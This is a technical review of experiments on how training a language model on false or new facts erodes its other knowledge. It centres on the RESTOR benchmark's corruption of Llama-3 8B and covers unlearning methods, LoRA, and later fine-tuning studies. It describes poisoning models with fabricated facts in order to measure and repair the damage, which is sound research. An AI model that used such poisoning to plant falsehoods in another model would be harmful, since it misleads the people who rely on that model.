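# Does false training data corrupt a language model's knowledge by relation or by entity?

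## The question: four levels at which false training data can do damage

By learning to predict the next word of text, a large language model picks up many facts, such as where someone was born or which city is a country's capital. These facts are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so further training can disturb them. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on false statements about 25 people. The model got worse at answering questions about those people and also about 25 others whom the statements did not concern. The researchers tentatively suggested that the model had generalised over kinds of fact, such as occupation or place of birth, so that false statements about some people's occupations damaged its knowledge of occupations in general. That may be right, but a model that had become worse at everything would have produced much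 the same result. To distinguish these explanations, we need some terms and a more detailed test.

### Facts, and how to test a model on them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Nelson Mandela, place of birth, Mvezo). The subject is an entity, such as a person or a city. The relation is a property that many entities have, and the object is the value of that property for the subject. Replacing the object with another of the same type is an easy way to produce a false fact that reads like a true one. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) drew the replacement from other triples with the same relation, so (France, capital, Paris) could become (France, capital, London).

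Researchers test a model on a triple by hiding the object and asking the model for it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) did this with fill-in-the-blank sentences and scored how highly the model ranked the right word within a fixed vocabulary. Rezaei and colleagues let the model write its own answer. Their model had not been trained to answer questions, so each prompt began with five solved examples of the same relation for other people and ended with the real question, such as "What is the occupation of Gubby Allen?" They sampled three answers and counted the fact as known if a second model judged most of them correct. The examples show what type of answer is expected, so a wrong answer tends to be of that type. In one printed sample, after training on false facts, the model gave Mandela's occupation as "musician" but still gave his birthplace as Mvezo.

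Corruption means a loss of correct answers of this kind, caused by further training on false statements. Targeted entities are those in the false training data, and all others are untargeted. Leakage means the loss of correct answers about untargeted entities.

### Further training, and how to undo it

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large and mixed body of text. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways of going on from there. Continued pretraining feeds the model more raw text, often from one domain. Fine-tuning trains it on labelled examples of a task, such as questions paired with answers, though many authors use "fine-tuning" loosely for both. The objective in continued pretraining is the same as before, and *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes it as

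$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{k}\log P_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}),$$

where θ stands for the weights and x_k for the k-th token (a word or piece of a word) of a text x. The loss is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a false sentence changes the weights in the same way as a true one. The sum also runs over every token, which means that a passage about Mandela the musician trains the model on the whole wording of the passage as well as on the one false word.

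Many of the experiments on false facts, *RESTOR* among them, do not adjust all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains small matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, a layer that used to compute θ₀x now computes

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x.$$

If θ₀ is a k × d matrix, θ_B is k × r and θ_A is r × d, with r much smaller than k or d. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a reduction of up to 10,000 times for GPT-3. After training, the product θ_Bθ_A can be added into θ₀. Every input x passes through the added matrices, whoever the question is about, and the output changes for any x that θ_A does not map to zero, so LoRA does not keep the new facts separate from the rest of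 the model.

Retraining from scratch without the bad data would certainly remove its influence, but this is too expensive for large models. Machine unlearning modifies the existing model to approximate that result. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) define the ideal outcome as a model that behaves like one trained only on the data worth keeping. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed. The retain set is in principle all the other data, though usually only a sample is used. The procedure trains the model on this sample during unlearning to preserve its other abilities.

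Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that this sample, the retain set, "defines the effective forget set", because nothing else limits what the procedure removes. They made models forget the Challenger disaster using an older training set in which the word "Challenger" occurred only in the material to be forgotten. With all but one of the methods they tried, the models then failed a question about which letter appears twice in the word.

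A model that forgets a false fact does not necessarily recover the true one. One unlearning method in *RESTOR* changed the model's answer for Mandela's occupation from musician to writer, which the judge still rejected, and its answer for his birthplace from the correct Mvezo to Johannesburg. Rezaei and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, restorative unlearning, which brings back the answers the model gave before it saw the false data.

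### Four levels of damage

Suppose the false texts give wrong occupations and citizenships to 25 people, including Mandela, but contain nothing false about anyone's birthplace or languages. The damage could then stop at any of four levels.

Fact-level damage is limited to the trained triples, so the model gets Mandela's occupation and citizenship wrong and everything else right. Entity-level damage also affects his birthplace and languages, but not facts about other people. Relation-level damage does not affect Mandela's birthplace, but it does affect the occupations of people the texts never named, such as Marie Curie. Global damage is not limited by entity or relation, so the model also gets worse on Curie's birthplace and perhaps on chemistry.

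"Entity-level" also has another meaning in the literature. Qiu and colleagues describe entity-level unlearning, a request to remove everything a model knows about some person or book. The term there refers to the scope of the request, which can be quite different from the scope of the damage done in carrying it out.

To separate the four levels, one sorts test questions by whether the false data mentioned their entity and whether it corrupted their relation, then measures how far accuracy fell in each of the four resulting groups. The figures below are invented. They show the drop, in percentage points, that each level would produce if damage occurred at that level alone.

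| Level of damage | Targeted entity, corrupted relation | Untargeted entity, corrupted relation | Targeted entity, uncorrupted relation | Untargeted entity, uncorrupted relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-level | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entity-level | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Relation-level | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Global | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

No two rows are the same, but most experiments fill in only part of a row. Comparing targeted with untargeted people on the corrupted relations gives the two left-hand numbers. If both are 18, the damage could equally be relation-level or global. If they are 18 and 0, it could be fact-level or entity-level.

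Research on model editing, which replaces one chosen fact with another, already has tests for individual cases. Cohen and colleagues test an uncorrupted relation of a targeted entity, which they call "relation specificity". After an edit to the siblings of the musician Prince, the model should still name his mother correctly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests the edited relation on an entity that was not edited. Its "neighborhood score" checks whether an edit to where Paris is located also changes the answer for Marseille.

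The audit only works if the left-hand column contains only trained triples. If the texts give Mandela a false occupation and Aaron Burr a false citizenship, Mandela's citizenship belongs to a targeted entity and a corrupted relation, but no false text mentioned it. The texts need to give every targeted person a false value for every corrupted relation, or the audit needs a separate group for these untrained pairs. The relations also have to be comparable. The model in *RESTOR* had high confidence on people's citizenship but was weak on causes of death, and accuracy cannot fall 18 points on a relation where it was already very low. One remedy is to run the experiment twice, swapping the corrupted and uncorrupted relations the second time.

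A further difficulty is the answer distribution, meaning how often each possible answer occurs for a relation, whichever entity the question is about. If the false texts contain many musicians, the model may start to answer "musician" more readily for everybody. In the audit this would count as relation-level damage, although the model need not have lost anything it knew about a particular person. (In the samples that Rezaei and colleagues print, Mandela and Burr both become musicians, but two answers are an anecdote.)

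### Mixtures, and the need for a truthful control

Real cases can be mixtures. Suppose the drops are 18, 12, 5 and 3 points, in the order of the table. If the effects of the four levels add up, the global part is the last figure, 3 points. Untargeted entities lost 12 points on corrupted relations, so the relation-level part is 12 − 3 = 9 points. Targeted entities lost 5 points on uncorrupted relations, so the entity-level part is 5 − 3 = 2 points. The remaining 4 of the 18 points are specific to the trained facts. When damage is heavy, the effects don't add up, because a model cannot lose the same answer twice, and the fact-level remainder comes out too small or even negative.

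Peleg and colleagues come close to a complete audit of these levels, though for unlearning rather than false data. They made a small Llama model forget the Challenger disaster, then tested it on other facts about the shuttle, on questions of the same form about unrelated subjects (a rough stand-in for a shared relation), and on general knowledge. Accuracy on the other shuttle facts fell from 44% to 0% with both unlearning methods, JensUn and GradDiff. On questions of the same form, it fell from 36% to 24% with JensUn and to 6% with GradDiff. On general knowledge, it rose from 86% to 88% with JensUn but fell to 64% with GradDiff. Both methods therefore did entity-level damage and also lowered accuracy on questions of the same form, but only GradDiff did clear global damage.

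Damage can also depend on how popular an answer is, which the audit does not use to group its questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, injected false objects into four models and found that the models were more likely to start getting a fact wrong if many other facts shared its answer. Popular answers occur in all four groups of questions, so this damage would look like a mixture, and an experimenter might miss its cause. Keeping the groups equal in popularity would help.

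Then there is the question of what falsehood had to do with it. Any further training can cost a model some of its knowledge, true texts included. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) deals with this by training a second copy of the model on truthful material and splitting the loss in two:

$$Acc_P - Acc_0 = (Acc_C - Acc_0) + (Acc_P - Acc_C).$$

Here Acc₀ is the accuracy of the original model, Acc_C that of the copy with clean training, and Acc_P that of the poisoned copy. The first bracket is the change that truthful training also causes; only the second is due to the false content. In two tests on 14,042 general exam questions, one with false material about a capital and one with false material about the spleen, most of the decline also occurred with truthful training. Without this control, an audit could show 18 in all four columns, and a reader would blame the false content for a decline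 caused mostly by additional training.

### Where facts sit and how damage spreads

An audit result of 18/18/0/0 would show how the damage spreads, but not where the model stores its knowledge. It would not establish that the model keeps occupations together in one place and that the false data spoiled that place. The model could instead hold a separate entry for each person and read all the entries through shared machinery. A change to that machinery would spoil answers about people whose entries are intact.

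Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report an example of this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, on invented biographies of two groups, A and B. Then they trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly returned as training went on, and then slowly eroded. No fact about A reappeared in the training data, so most of the facts must have survived the collapse for recall to return.

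They reproduced the pattern in an associative memory, a simple model of fact storage in which weights map a key (the query) to a value (the answer). Training there shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, leaving their positions relative to one another almost unchanged. This shift made the facts unreadable together without erasing them. The new biographies added people and contradicted nothing, so the experiment shows that separately held facts can fail as a group. It is still unknown whether false facts about known people work the same way.

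An accuracy score doesn't show whether a missed fact was erased or is only inaccessible. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the same point about uncorrupted models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first by having them complete the original passage and then by asking questions in other wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when completing the passages, but failed to recall 25–33% reliably when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

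*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) defines forgetting as spurious if performance has dropped but some change to the model restores it to the old level. The material used to restore it must not contain the lost facts, since the model could otherwise relearn them.

Anyone repairing a corrupted model needs both pieces of information. They need to know how far the damage spreads to decide what to check. If the damage is at the fact level, they only need to check the false triples. If it is at the relation level, checking those triples misses most of the damage. Someone who tests only the 25 named people could conclude that the repair worked while the model still gives the wrong occupation for thousands of others. Global damage may be a reason to abandon targeted repair and restore an earlier saved copy of the model.

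The kind of repair that can work depends on whether the stored facts are gone or only hidden. If they are gone, the model has to relearn them from correct data, which is feasible for 25 people but impractical for everyone who has an occupation. If a shared change has hidden them, reversing that change could restore them all at once, including facts about people nobody thought to list. Palit and colleagues did a version of this in a pretrained language model, restoring its recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. Knowing where a fact is stored may be of limited use for repair. Hase and colleagues located 652 facts inside the model GPT-J and found that a fact's apparent location gave almost no indication of which layer to edit to change it.

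## The experiment behind the claim: false facts about 25 people, errors about 25 others

The evidence that false facts about some people damage a model's answers about others comes from four percentages in an appendix to *RESTOR* (Rezaei et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). *RESTOR* is a benchmark for comparing unlearning methods, so Rezaei and colleagues needed a model that had lost some of its knowledge. They cover the test for leakage to other people in one short paragraph, and the interpretation of its results depends on how they had damaged the model.

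### Making the false texts

Rezaei and colleagues drew 1,051 facts about 50 people, about 21 per person, from Wikidata, a public database of triples. The people range from the footballer Ronaldinho and the YouTuber PewDiePie to the painter Kubota Beisen. For some of these facts, they replaced the true object with a false one that was plausible for the relation. They then picked five false facts about one person at random, asked GPT-4 to write a passage containing them, and repeated this until they had 3,000 passages. They told GPT-4 that the person was imaginary, presumably so that it would not correct the facts.

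One sample passage describes Aaron Burr, an American vice-president of the early 1800s, as a Stanford graduate and small business owner with the family name Williams who plays defensive tackle for the Miami Heat. Each value is plausible for its own relation, but the Miami Heat are a basketball team and defensive tackle is a position in American football.

The 3,000 passages contain five false facts each, for a total of 15,000 mentions. Each false fact appears about 60 times, so there must be about 250 different ones, a little under a quarter of the 1,051. Most of the test questions therefore probably concern facts that no passage contradicted. Even the accuracy for a targeted person covers both falsified facts and facts that no passage contradicted, so it does not belong entirely in the audit's first column.

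The researchers trained Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on these passages. They used continued pretraining with LoRA for five epochs, or passes through the whole set, so each false fact appeared about 300 times in training. They then asked the model the test questions and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. When they checked 100 of its judgments by hand, 94 were right. They made the grading lenient on purpose, instructing GPT-3.5 to accept "military personnel" for a military leader. When a question had several correct answers, such as the six occupations Wikidata lists for Mandela, any one was enough.

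### Why true sentences made the damage worse

In some versions of the passages, Rezaei and colleagues mixed the false facts with true ones about other entities, mostly countries and landmarks. For a given k, each passage contains five false facts and 5k true ones. In a sample with k = 2, one sentence pairs the false claim that Burr is a small business owner with the true one that "China shares a border with Mongolia". Before this training, the model answered 65.84% of the questions correctly.

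| k | True facts per passage | Average tokens per passage | Accuracy after training | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46 | 61.46% | 4.38 |
| 1 | 5 | 124 | 50.71% | 15.13 |
| 2 | 10 | 180 | 49.35% | 16.49 |
| 3 | 15 | 233 | 50.36% | 15.48 |
| 4 | 20 | 283 | 45.72% | 20.12 |
| 5 | 25 | 326 | 44.45% | 21.39 |

The damage grew almost fivefold while the share of the text's facts that were false fell from 100% to one in six. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the added context makes the false facts more effective by making the passages longer and more varied.

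The drop at k = 0 is also smaller than expected. If the false facts were a random quarter of the total, the model originally knew about 66% of them, so learning every false value should have lowered its score by about 16 points. The score fell by only 4.38. Even after some 300 exposures, most of the false facts did not show up in the model's answers. One possible reason appears in the sample passage for k = 0, where GPT-4 worked the false surname into the man's name and wrote about "Aaron Burr Williams", who reads like a different person. In the k = 2 version, the subject is plain Aaron Burr, and the surname comes later in a separate clause.

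At k = 5, the loss is instead larger than the false facts should explain, at 21.39 points rather than 16. The model probably also lost some facts that no passage had contradicted. But if the researchers happened to falsify only facts that the model knew, 250 of them could account for almost 24 points, enough to explain the whole loss.

The true sentences may also have done harm. Going from k = 0 to k = 5 increases the training text from about 137,000 to 978,000 tokens per epoch, and nearly all the added text is about things other than the 50 people. Training on so many disconnected sentences about countries and monuments might make a model lose some of its knowledge about people. This damage would be global and unrelated to shared relations such as occupation. A truthful control, trained only on the same true facts, would settle this. Varying k cannot replace that control because every version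 of the passages contains the false facts.

Longer training also increased the damage. In a separate series with k = 4, accuracy fell to 62.15% after three epochs, 58.37% after five, 51.84% after eight and 50.22% after ten. The five-epoch figure does not agree with the table above. The main setup also appears to use five epochs, but its model with k = 4 scored 45.72%, which is 12.65 points lower and below even the ten-epoch result in the second series. In a third series, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the passages in different words, and accuracy at k = 4 was just under 40%. The different wording may explain the third result, but the descriptions of the first two runs do not explain the gap between them. Corruption runs with the same described setup can evidently differ by almost as much as the leakage effect itself.

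### The comparison between the two groups

For the leakage test, Rezaei and colleagues divided the 50 people into two groups of 25 and trained the model on false facts about only the first group. They then tested it on both.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted people | 66.31% | 48.66% | 17.65 |
| Untargeted people | 64.97% | 50.32% | 14.65 |

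The drop for the untargeted people is 83% as large as the drop for the targeted people (14.65 / 17.65).

With a limited number of questions, some of this could be chance. The researchers do not give the number of questions per group, but they had 951 for evaluation, so suppose that each group had about 475. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the drop in the untargeted group we have to combine two of these:

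$$SE_{\text{drop}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.650 \times 0.350}{475} + \frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{475}} \approx 0.032.$$

The drop of 14.65 points is more than four and a half times this standard error of 3.2 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 21 points. The formula treats the tests before and after training as independent samples, but both tests used the same questions, so the true standard error is probably smaller. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the leakage.

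The difference between the groups is 3.00 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +12. The data are compatible with no difference and also with substantially more damage to the targeted people. The 83% is therefore imprecise and could easily have come out as 60% or 100%.

The groups may have been smaller. The smallest sizes that reproduce the published percentages are 187 questions in the targeted group, where correct answers fall from 124 to 91, and 157 in the untargeted group, where they fall from 102 to 79. The untargeted drop would then still be 2.7 times its standard error of 5.5 points. Answers about the same person also tend to be right or wrong together, because a model that saw little about someone in training will miss most of the facts about them. Questions about 25 people are therefore less informative than several hundred unrelated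 questions would be.

None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs, which the conflicting figures for k = 4 suggest is large. This omission matters more for the size of each drop than for the comparison between the groups, because both groups were tested on the same model and an unusually destructive run would have made both drops larger.

### Relation-level or global damage?

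In the appendix, Rezaei and colleagues write that the similar drops "could be attributed to the overlap in relations shared among these entities" and that the corruption "seems to more affect relations than entity-relation pairs". They are firmer in the main text, where they place the corruption "predominantly at the relation level" and refer to the same appendix in a footnote.

The two drops fill only the left-hand columns of the audit. If the effects of the four levels add up, then

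$$\text{relation} + \text{global} = 14.65, \qquad \text{fact} + \text{entity} = 3.00.$$

The experiment therefore rules out purely fact-level and purely entity-level damage, but it cannot show how much of the 14.65 points is relation-level damage and how much is global. The researchers compare relations with entity-relation pairs, which amounts to comparing relation-level with fact-level damage. Their data support their claim on that comparison, but the comparison leaves out global damage.

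The 3.00-point difference is also smaller than one might expect. If about a quarter of the targeted people's facts were falsified, as in the main dataset, and the model learned all the false values, it should have lost those answers on top of the damage both groups shared. Since the shared damage left about half of all answers correct, the extra loss should have been about 12 points, which is at the very edge of the interval. The model seems to have learned rather few of the falsehoods while becoming considerably worse at answering questions about people.

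The paper's sample answers hint at the same thing. The sample passages describe Burr as a small business owner named Williams, but the corrupted model called him a musician and still gave his family name as Burr. These samples probably come from a different run, because neither Burr nor Mandela is on the list of 50 people. Other passages may also have given Burr other occupations. Sorting the wrong answers in both groups would test this systematically. Answers that match the false value for that person would show that the model had learned the individual facts. If the model mostly gave untargeted people values that were common in the passages, such as "musician", that would show that its answer distribution had shifted. Wrong answers that follow neither pattern would suggest a more general loss.

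The researchers examined the probabilities behind the answers, using the model trained with k = 4 and questions that only the clean model had answered correctly. Corruption made the original answers much less likely and the new wrong answers more likely. The second finding was almost guaranteed, because they had collected the wrong answers by sampling from the corrupted model. A sharper test would measure the probability of the injected values for people in both groups.

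### Confounds in the design

Because all 50 entities are people, the experiment can't distinguish relation-level damage from a general decline in recalling facts about people. Occupation, citizenship and place of birth are all facts about people, so a model with this general decline would have shown the same drops in both groups, even if it still recalled facts about rivers or companies just as well. Detecting the decline would take questions about other kinds of entity, preferably including some that share a relation with people, such as the place where a company or person is based.

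A more basic problem is that Rezaei and colleagues report one average accuracy per group, with no separate figure for relations that the false passages left alone. That figure may be hard to obtain afterwards, because 250 false facts spread across the usual relations would leave few common ones untouched. An experimenter would have to choose some relations in advance, keep them out of the false passages, and test them with questions that don't contain the answer. In the samples, the corrupted model still gave Burr's first and last names correctly, but the question already contained both. Relations like these would look undamaged almost whatever had happened to the model.

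The five solved examples in each test prompt could also have affected the result. The clean and corrupted models received identical prompts, so bad wording alone cannot explain a drop in accuracy. But the corrupted model may have become worse at using the examples. This is a general skill, so losing some of it would lower accuracy for both groups by similar amounts even if every stored fact were intact. The passages with added context might contribute to such a loss, because their neighbouring sentences are often unrelated and training on them could make the model rely less on earlier text. This is speculation, but testing the model without examples would be an easy check.

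The examples could also make the test underestimate the damage, because five correct occupations in a row may help a damaged model answer the sixth question. In the prompt that the researchers print as an illustration, one of the five examples is the actress Radhika Apte, who is also among the 50 people being tested. Another gives "Grayston Burgess" as the occupation of Grayston Burgess, which may lead the model to repeat a name instead of recalling a fact.

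Finally, the leakage test used a single corruption dataset, which the researchers do not identify. The targeted people lost 17.65 points, which is within the range for the runs with added context (15 to 21 points) and far above the loss in the run without it (4 points). The passages in the leakage test therefore probably contained at least as many true facts about other things as false facts about the 25 people. If so, the lack of a truthful control matters here, because the true sentences could have caused part of the drop in both groups. A common shift in the model's internal representations could also have caused part of it. It would help to repeat the test at several values of k and to swap the targeted and untargeted groups.

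### The same corruption in other models

The corruption seen in Llama-3 8B also appeared when Rezaei and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B at k = 4. In a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) trained two more models on the benchmark's false passages: a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, and OLMo-2-7B, an open research model.

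| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (k = 4) | 65.84% | 45.72% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B (k = 4) | 51.95% | 35.03% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.80% | 44.31% | 32% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49.76% | 37.60% | 24% |

All four models lost between a quarter and a third of their original accuracy, though they started at different levels. The instruction-tuned model did no better than the others, so the damage is not limited to models that have only gone through pretraining. But these experiments repeat only the first column of the audit, because the follow-up study treats all 1,051 questions as questions about targeted people and has no separate untargeted group. The leakage result therefore still depends on one run of Llama-3 8B. It would be easy to repeat on the other three models, since the code and data are public and the test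 only requires leaving half of the people out of the false passages.

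## Fine-tuning on new facts: is a shared relation enough to cause errors?

*RESTOR* left open whether false facts about some people damage a model's knowledge of the same relation for everyone, or just make the model worse in general. In other experiments that bear on this question, researchers teach a model facts it didn't know, without trying to mislead it, and then count how many old facts it gets wrong. Some of these experiments have the control that *RESTOR* lacked, and two come close to separating the effect of the relation from the effect of the entities' names.

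### New facts and the loss of old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic design in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata triples, and tested which answers Google's PaLM 2-S model already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, recording the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as Unknown if none of these answers was right, and as HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions that differed in their share of Unknown facts.

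The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. When trained only on Unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs, when it had learned the whole training set.

The training questions covered 12 relations. Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven relations that were absent from training, such as who founded a company or wrote a book, after discarding five candidates that were too similar to the trained ones. They summarised the results with a linear model,

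$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{kn}\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} + \beta_{unk}\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|},$$

where |D| is the number of training facts, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and Unknown facts that the model has learned so far. For the trained relations, β_kn was 7.3 and β_unk was −8.3. For the untrained relations, they were 3.2 and −3.0. Replacing a fully learned set of known facts with a fully learned set of Unknown ones therefore costs 15.6 points on the trained relations and 6.2 points on the others.

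In the audit's terms, about 40% of the loss looks global and the rest looks relation-level. But the trained relations are mostly about people, places and musicians, while the untrained ones are about books, songs, products and companies. If damage spreads between similar entities, this difference would also make it weaker on the untrained relations.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge. That would explain why the damage spread across relations. It would also mean that the names of the new entities make no difference, which a later experiment tested.

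### When the loss occurs and how to prevent it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the design with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a work's language and a work's country of origin. They then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts with the same relations. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. Two larger models scored 11 to 12 points lower than when trained on known facts alone.

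Fine-tuning itself therefore did not cause the loss of facts that the model knew well. But for facts that it got right only occasionally, when its answers were sampled at random, accuracy fell from about 15% to 4–5% even without any Unknown facts in training. The questions in *RESTOR* were not limited to facts the model knew well, so its true sentences may still have done some of the harm.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained only some of the weights. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately.

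| Weights trained | New facts learned | Trained known facts correct | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, known facts only | none given | 99.9% | 95.8% |

It is tempting to conclude that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers. But with attention-only training the model learned almost none of the new facts, so there was little to disturb the old ones. The table shows that forgetting accompanies the learning of new facts, whichever weights do the learning. (In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues also state that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, which contradicts the first row.)

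They could also prevent most of the forgetting while still teaching the new facts. In self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy of it as a "teacher", and continued training on the full set with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\theta}\right).$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The KL term, averaged over token positions, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ controls how sharply both sets of probabilities favour the most likely tokens. With this penalty, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts and ended at 90.8% on the held-out ones, about 2 points below the peak.

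The model therefore had enough capacity for both the old and the new facts. Methods that restrict the weights instead of the outputs worked less well. The best of them, LoRA, which *RESTOR* also used, left held-out accuracy at 83.4%.

### One relation, four kinds of name

The most direct evidence against a simple relation-level explanation comes from a test in which Kaplan and colleagues kept the relation fixed. They invented places and assigned each one to a country, always using the question "Which country is X located in?" Some names combined fragments of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate kinds were place-like names with one or two fragments replaced by pieces of random identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to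 those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 new facts of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Loss on held-out real places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Place-like, two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place-like, one fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Built entirely from real place names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

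The model lost five times as much when the new names resembled real ones, even though the relation, the question and the number of new facts were the same in every row and the model learned all the new facts each time. If learning thousands of arbitrary answers damaged the relation "country" as a whole, it should have caused about as much loss in the first row as in the last. With a million new facts, the difference was larger still, with a loss of 39 points for place-like names and at most 4 for identifiers. A shared relation is therefore not enough to cause much forgetting. The habit of guessing that Gekhman and colleagues proposed also has trouble explaining the difference, since the model had equal opportunity to acquire it in every row.

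If the effects are additive, relation-level and global damage together account for at most about 2 of the 10.3 points, and the rest depends on the names. Kaplan and colleagues explain this dependence with an associative memory in which similar keys interfere with one another.

A change in the answer distribution does not explain the result either. If the model had only become more likely to output "Greece" for every place, the names of the new places should not have mattered. The researchers also replaced the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels. After training on a million facts, the model lost 38 to 41 points when the new places had place-like names, whatever the answers were, and about 4 points when they had identifiers instead.

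Competition between answers seems to play some part. In the test with 10,000 place-like names, the researchers applied the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and the loss fell from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The new facts seem to shift probability among plausible answers, but mainly for places whose names resemble the new ones.

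One limit of this experiment is that the prefix "Loc_" gives the model an easy way to treat the identifiers separately, while ordinary text has no such marker. The people in *RESTOR* had real names, so the last row is the closest comparison, and it leads us to expect leakage. But the experiment changes how we might explain that leakage. The model may have lost correct answers about the untargeted people because it represents them much like the targeted ones, and not just because they also have occupations and birthplaces. One could check this by testing whether the model lost the most correct answers about the untargeted people who are most similar to the targeted ones.

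"Bergadena" is similar to real cities in two ways: it shares fragments of spelling with them, and the model represents it as something like a city. A classifier trained to recognise cities from the model's internal representations gave place-like names an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.29 for identifiers. If the damage depends on the model representing a name as a city, it affects a category of entity. That would be hard to distinguish in practice from relation-level damage, because a relation such as "country" applies mainly to certain categories.

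Finally, Kaplan and colleagues did not test other relations after this training, so the right-hand columns of the audit are empty, as they are for *RESTOR*. We don't know whether learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model worse at naming the river that runs through a real city.

### One pool of names, several relations

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, kept the type of name fixed and varied the relation. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other 1,000. In four other versions, they replaced all the training questions for one relation with questions about the 1,000 people the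 model had never seen.

Averaged over the four versions, accuracy fell by 29 points on the relation with new facts and by only 1.5 points on the other three. It fell by 3.5 points on a general set of real Wikidata questions. A repeat of the experiment with real facts from EntityQuestions produced average losses of 36.9% on the relation with new facts, 3.3% on the other relations and 6.9% on the general set.

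This is weaker evidence for relation-level damage than it looks, because the design exaggerates the contrast. The other three relations still had 1,000 known people each in the training data, and known facts protect a relation. Dang and colleagues showed this by replacing only some of the facts for one relation. Performance declined gradually at first if they kept the remaining known facts in training, and much faster if they removed them.

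The general questions are a fairer comparison because they had less of this protection. The model started at only 19.9% on them and dropped 3.5 points, losing about 18% of its original accuracy. On the relation with new facts, it lost 54%. The proportional loss was therefore about three times as large on that relation, whereas the comparison between trained relations suggests a factor of 20.

There is also the question of whether the damage attached to the relation or to the wording of the question. Dang and colleagues tested this with questions that required some reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number. On the exact type of question they had trained with new facts, the average loss was 25.6%. They then varied the wording and the meaning separately:

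| Test question compared with the trained one | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, similar wording | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 5.9% |

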